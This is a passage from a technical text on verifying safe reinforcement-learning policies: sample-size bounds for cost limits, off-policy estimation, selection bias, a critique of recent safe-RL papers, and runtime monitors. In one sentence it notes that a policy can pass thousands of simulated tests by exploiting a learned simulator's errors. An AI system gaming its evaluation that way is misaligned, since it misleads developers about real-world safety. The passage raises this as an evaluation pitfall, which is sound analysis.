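Kwon and colleagues tested the shield together with a training objective that discourages violations, on two simulated robots and four tasks. The tests used friction-like properties and gravity outside the training range, and more obstacles than in training. The combination earned high rewards with few violations. Of the standard algorithms, which were given the true hidden properties, two earned high rewards with many violations, and one kept violations low but often did the task badly. The shield's full check ran on 6% to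 23% of steps and added at most about 0.3 seconds to an episode of two to three seconds. Violations became rarer but did not disappear, as one would expect with a target miss rate of 2%.

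## Testing a predicted cost against its limit before deployment

In the running example, the decision rule accepts a policy because its predicted cost of 19 plus a margin of 5 is below the limit of 25. A developer who doubts the margin can instead measure the cost, either by running the policy or by using records from an earlier policy. Measuring requires no kernel, prior or ensemble, but it can require a lot of data, and the result holds only for conditions similar to those in which the data were collected.

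### Trial runs for an average cost

Suppose the policy no longer changes, and each episode costs between 0 and 100 points. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent episodes can fall below the true expected cost. If $R$ is the width of the cost range, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,J_c \ge \bar C + t\,\big] \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\Big),$$

where $J_c$ is the true expected cost and $\bar C$ the observed average. If the developer observes an average of 20, the gap to the limit is $t = 5$. For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives

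$$n \ge \frac{100^2 \times \ln 20}{2 \times 5^2} \approx 599.$$

About 600 episodes are enough. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the observed average cost and the limit, so an observed average of 24 would require about 15,000 episodes.

A test may need six hundred episodes even when a policy's costs vary by only 4 points between them, because a small sample can't rule out rare, high-cost episodes. A policy that costs 19 in 92% of episodes and 100 in the other 8% has an expected cost of 25.5, which is over the limit. But 20 trial episodes have a 19% chance of all costing exactly 19.

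A refinement called the empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance $V$ of the costs. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true expected cost exceeds the observed average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With a standard deviation of 4, this margin drops to 5 points after about 205 episodes. The first term is then only 0.8 and the second is 4.2, so most of the margin allows for high-cost episodes that have not yet occurred.

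Both calculations assume that the developer fixes the number of episodes in advance. A developer who checks the bound repeatedly and stops as soon as it passes has several chances to be wrong. Planning ten checks and giving each a tenth of the 5% error probability raises the number of episodes needed for Hoeffding's bound from 600 to about 1,060.

Trial runs also incur the cost they measure. At 20 points per episode, 600 episodes add up to 12,000 points. That total may be acceptable if each point represents a brief wheel skid, but not if it represents an injury.

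### Trial runs for a rare failure

If harm is a single event, such as a collision, the developer wants to show that its probability per run is at most some small $p$. A policy that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4,740 runs. A policy only slightly better than required will probably not pass. Even one with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finishing 2,995 runs without a failure.

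Very strict requirements would take impossibly long to test this way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. They consider it reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the formula above, a test would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine.

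Finding and repairing faults does not avoid the problem. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold while total testing time rose 11.7-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, and only a long failure-free period afterwards gives confidence that it has not. A policy that keeps learning has the same problem, because 2,995 successful runs are evidence about the policy that produced them, not about the next update.

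Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a car is at least as safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. They found that some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles, which existing test fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and called for new test methods and adaptable regulation.

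Engineers have since mostly refined these calculations rather than replaced them. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more frequent. He read from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and air bags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal, but that holds only if driverless cars have similar kinds of crashes to human-driven ones. A car that crashes rarely but at full speed would do well on this measure and still kill more people.

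Simulation makes the number of runs less of an obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their paper 18 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether to trust the test equipment and the procedure that decides if an outcome was correct. Littlewood and Strigini still consider their basic message valid, but say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. If they rewrote the paper, they would give more weight to epistemic uncertainty about the safety claim itself.

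Simulators also let engineers create dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose one episode in 1,000 has an icy road, and the policy fails in half of these and in no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and as calculated above, 2,995 randomly sampled episodes might well include no failure. If the engineers simulate 100 icy episodes instead, they will see about 50 failures. Multiplying that 50% failure rate by the 1-in-1,000 frequency of ice gives the correct overall rate. But they have to know beforehand that ice is dangerous and how often it occurs.

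Wang and colleagues write that evidence from a model used as an evaluator depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether its simulated conditions cover the real ones. If a developer trains and tests a policy in the same learned simulator, the policy may pass thousands of runs by exploiting the simulator's errors.

### Estimating the cost from logged data

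If running the new policy is too dangerous, the developer may still have records of an earlier one. Off-policy evaluation estimates the cost of one policy from episodes that another policy produced. The simplest method, importance weighting, gives each recorded episode a weight that compares how likely the two policies were to take its actions:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C_i.$$

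Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $b$ the earlier one, $H$ the number of steps and $C_i$ the recorded cost of episode $i$. Episodes get more weight if the new policy would produce them more often than the earlier one. The probabilities of moving from one state to another are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the developer does not need a model of the system. Averaged over possible logs, the estimate equals the new policy's true cost.

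The method requires that the earlier policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and that the log includes those probabilities. Many robot controllers always choose the same action in a given state. Their logs contain no information about other actions in that state, and every episode gets a weight of zero if the new policy always acts differently.

Even when the earlier policy tried every action, long episodes increase the number of logged episodes the developer needs. The table shows the average squared weight when the earlier policy chose between two actions at random at every step and the new policy prefers the first. This average is roughly how many times as many logged episodes as trial runs the developer needs.

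| New policy's chance of the first action | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 50 |
| 70% | 4.4 | 2.8 million |
| 90% | 141 | $3 \times 10^{21}$ |

In the first row, 600 trial runs correspond to about 900 logged episodes of 10 steps, but 30,000 episodes of 100 steps. The other two policies would need impractically many logged episodes at 100 steps.

The importance-weighted estimate of cost is right on average, but with a small log it is usually too low, so an unsafe policy can appear to meet its limit. Suppose the logged policy chooses equally between two actions and the new policy chooses one of them 60% of the time. An ordinary logged episode of 100 steps has each action about 50 times, so its weight is $1.2^{50} \times 0.8^{50}$, or 0.13. The weights average 1 only because a few rare episodes have enormous ones, and a small log probably contains none of these. Developers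 can check for this by averaging the weights in the log. If the average is far below 1, the log does not support the estimate, even if the estimated cost is well below the limit.

A better formula cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose the new policy always takes the first action, for ten steps. The random policy does this in one episode out of 1,024 on average, so a log of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no such episode. Now suppose two possible worlds differ only in the final cost of this exact sequence, which is 0 in one and 100 in the other. If the log doesn't contain the sequence, it looks the same in both worlds, and no method can distinguish them. A 95% chance of seeing the sequence at least once requires about 3,070 episodes for ten steps and over 3 million for 20. More generally, Jiang and Li proved in 2016 that if the state has to record the whole history, the squared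 product of the ratios appears in a lower limit on the variance of every unbiased method.

If the current state contains everything that matters for the future, a developer can compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, instead of comparing whole sequences. The ratios of these frequencies do not multiply over the episode, but the developer has to estimate them, as when reweighting errors for conformal prediction.

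Another improvement, the doubly robust estimator, combines the log with a learned cost model. For a single decision per episode it is

$$\hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(C_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat Q$ is the model's predicted cost for the recorded action and $\hat V$ its average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. The first term is the model's answer, and the second corrects it with the errors the model made on the log. If the predictions average 19 and the weighted errors average 7, the estimate is 26 and the policy is over the limit. A good model makes the errors small, and large weights then do less harm. A bad model does not bias the result if the weights are correct. For long episodes, developers apply the correction at every step, and the weights grow as before.

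None of these methods helps in a region the log does not cover, such as a slope when all the data came from a flat floor.

### Choosing the cheapest of several policies

So far the developer has tested one policy, chosen beforehand. More often the developer has several candidates and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. That estimate is biased even if each candidate's estimate is unbiased.

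Suppose 20 policies all have a true cost of 26, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 2.5. The lowest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard errors below zero. The lowest estimate is therefore about 21.3 on average, and the developer would conclude that the policy is well within the limit of 25.

A margin helps, but it is not enough when a policy is chosen from many candidates. With a margin of two standard errors, an estimate has to be 20 or lower to pass. A single policy with a true cost of 26 passes with a probability of 0.8%, but the chance that at least one of 20 such policies passes is 15%. The lowest estimate falls below that policy's true cost by an average of 3.2 standard errors with 1,000 candidates and 4.9 with a million, and a learning algorithm may consider very many. The effect is smaller if the candidates are similar,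 because their errors are then similar, or if their true costs differ by much more than the errors.

The remedy is to test the chosen policy on data not used to choose it. The new estimate is unbiased because its error did not affect the choice, so the 600 episodes from Hoeffding's inequality are enough. The alternative is to make the bounds hold for all 20 policies at once by allowing each a 0.25% chance of error, which takes about 1,200 episodes per policy, or 24,000 in total.

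If the chosen policy fails the test and the developer tests the runner-up on the same episodes, those episodes have influenced the choice and are no longer fresh. The developer has to either test the runner-up on new episodes or plan for several attempts from the start and divide the 5% error probability among them.

With a learned simulator, the source of the fresh data also matters. New imagined episodes remove the random error from simulating too few, but they contain the same model errors that may have made the policy's predicted cost too low. To detect those errors, the developer needs new episodes from the real system or an independent simulator.

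### What recent safe-learning papers measure

Many recent methods learn a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost from a given state and action. Training searches for actions with high reward and low predicted cost, so the selection problem recurs at every update. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) names underestimated cost as a main reason why these methods exceed their limits when they learn from stored experience. Its method, COX-Q, trains several critics that each predict a range of possible costs, and uses the disagreement between them to guide exploration.

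Of the three recent papers considered here, Li and colleagues' comes closest to testing the predictions themselves. On five simulated navigation tasks, they compared their critic's predicted cost with the cost of recorded test episodes. The critic underestimated cost early in training, when the robots also exceeded the limit. Its average error then approached zero, while the other methods' critics stayed too cautious or were unstable. This comparison tests the average prediction but not the margin around it. Li and colleagues name the reliability of their epistemic uncertainty estimates as the study's major limitation. Their critics all learn from the same mixture of predictions, so they may become too similar for their predictions to differ in unfamiliar situations.

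The tests also included simulated driving, with 2,000 episodes in each of three situations. A collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation adds 10 points to the cost. The limit was 0.01, which allows about one such event per 1,000 episodes.

| Situation | Unsafe events in 2,000 episodes | Average cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 103 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Intersection | 14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
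| T-junction | 21 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues chose a limit that the car could not meet, to test how the method explores under pressure. They report that COX-Q had the best safety performance overall, but it exceeded the limit by a factor of 7 to 52. Even 2,000 episodes without an event would not have shown compliance, because they would only show that the rate is at most 0.15%, which is above the limit. The researchers trained each method only once on these tasks, so small differences, such as COX-Q's 12 collisions against 18 for a rival method at the intersection, may be due to chance.

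*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) presents the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC). USC measures uncertainty by how much a predicted cost would change if the critic's weights moved in directions that the training data barely constrain. During training, it raises predicted costs more where this uncertainty is high, and further where the predicted cost is above average. It then trains the critic on the most uncertain cases, using costs interpolated from their nearest neighbours. The interpolation assumes that cost changes smoothly between neighbours, which the data cannot prove, and it lowers the uncertainty without any new measurement.

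They call the uncertainty estimates "well-calibrated" because prediction errors rose almost steadily with the estimated uncertainty, and fell when they kept only the most confident predictions. Both results show how well the estimates rank errors, but RWM-U's spread also ranked errors well although it was far too small. They also compared the critic's map of predicted costs with the true map on one navigation task. USC's error in the slopes of the map was 0.10, against 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic. But a critic whose predictions were too low by the same amount everywhere would have no slope error.

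The costs in deployment show why the size matters. Bethell and colleagues ran each trained policy ten times on six tasks.

| Task | Limit | Average cost during training | Average cost in ten deployment runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.05 | 20.30 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.02 | 15.90 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 6.32 | 13.60 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.20 | 2.45 |
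| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Four of the six deployment averages were above the limit. On CarGoal2, a policy whose cost was almost exactly at the limit in training had four times that cost in deployment. The standard deviation was large, at 24.6, so ten runs give only a rough estimate.

The good result on CarGoal1 is just as uncertain. The reported average cost is 0.70 with a deviation of 2.10. Since costs cannot be negative, ten runs can produce these figures only if nine had zero cost and one had a cost of about 7. The rival method, with an average of 2.00 and a deviation of 6.00, must likewise have had one run with a cost of about 20. The comparison between the two methods therefore depends on one bad run from each.

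Low cost can also be misleading if a method doesn't complete its task. Two rival methods had no violations on either button task, but one never completed either task, and the other completed only half its runs on one and none on the other. USC completed all its runs on the five tasks with a recorded success rate. The short version that Bethell and colleagues published in 2026 includes the training averages but omits the uncertainty tests and deployment results.

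The third method checks predicted states instead of predicted cost. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to predict regions that should contain every state the system could reach over the next few steps. Its filter, UPSi, changes a proposed action if the regions leave the safe area or include states where the model is too uncertain. UPSi measures certainty for each state and action by dividing the noise variance by the total variance, and a ratio near 1 counts as certain.

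They proved that the regions contain all reachable states if the model has negligible bias wherever the ratio is high, among other conditions. They then tested the regions against 100,000 simulated runs of a pole balanced on a cart, and every run stayed inside. But they assumed the model was already in its certain region and that they knew the limits on the noise and on how sharply the system's behaviour can change. The test therefore shows that the regions allow for enough noise, but it doesn't check whether a high ratio means a small bias.

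There is reason to doubt that it does, because networks can mistake their own bias for noise, as in the earlier example where they estimated a noise level of 4 as 8.1. With a spread of 2.5, this raises the ratio from 0.72 to 0.91, so a filter that requires at least 0.8 would reject the good model and accept the biased one.

For their main comparison, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the method in ways that they say break its formal guarantees. They then counted failures during training on three simulated tasks, including a drone, with eight random seeds each. UPSi had substantially fewer failures than an earlier filter of the same type and earned about the same reward. This is evidence that UPSi is a better filter, but it does not show how often the simplified version's predicted regions are right.

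The three papers' main results don't include how often a predicted interval for an episode's cost contained the actual cost. COX-Q's critics already predict a range of costs, and Li and colleagues have recorded episodes to compare it with, so they could check this without further runs. Conformal prediction could also turn the recorded errors into intervals that contain the actual cost at a guaranteed average rate.

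### What monitoring adds during operation

Some errors become visible only once the system is running, when a monitor such as UNISafe can hand control to a backup policy. Eilers, Burton and colleagues say in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* that such a monitor counts as a safety measure only if it detects the kinds of novelty that increase risk, accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

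To detect unfamiliar situations, Eilers and colleagues train several agents and count how many choose each action. Agreement suggests that the situation is familiar. But if an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side, half the agents may go left and half right, and the detector would raise a false alarm. They therefore subtract the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. This reduces false alarms but does not help with errors that all the agents share.

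A monitor can also make a small failure rate easier to demonstrate. If dangerous situations arise in at most 1% of runs, and the monitor fails to handle at most 10% of them, the failure rate is at most 0.1%. With no bad outcome in either test, it takes 299 runs to show the first limit with 95% confidence and 29 staged dangerous situations to show the second. The two limits together then have at least 90% confidence. Testing the 0.1% limit directly would take 2,995 runs for 95% confidence. The smaller tests are enough only if the staged situations resemble the ones that will really occur.

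The table lists the properties a developer might want to verify for the policy with the cost limit of 25. All the checks assume that the policy and the model stay unchanged afterwards.

| Property | Check before deployment | What monitoring adds |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost under the tested conditions | Yes, with about 600 fresh episodes if the average is 20 | Measures the cost so far and can stop an episode near the limit |
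| Average coverage of the predicted intervals under the tested conditions | Yes, by counting how many fresh outcomes fall inside | Shows when misses become more frequent |
| Whether a larger spread means a larger error | Yes, by comparing the two rankings on recorded cases | Selects cases to refer to a person or a backup policy |
| Failure rate under the tested conditions | Yes, down to about 3 divided by the number of failure-free runs | Can prevent some failures if the warning comes in time |
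| Cost of a policy that has never run | Only if the log includes its actions and the weights average about 1 | Replaces the estimate with measured costs |
| Cost in regions the data never include | No, only by assuming smoothness, a prior or a simulator | Detects an unfamiliar state only if the spread or the prediction error rises there |
| Coverage after a future shift | No, unless the developer knows its form and size | Detects the shift after it has begun, sometimes after the first harm |
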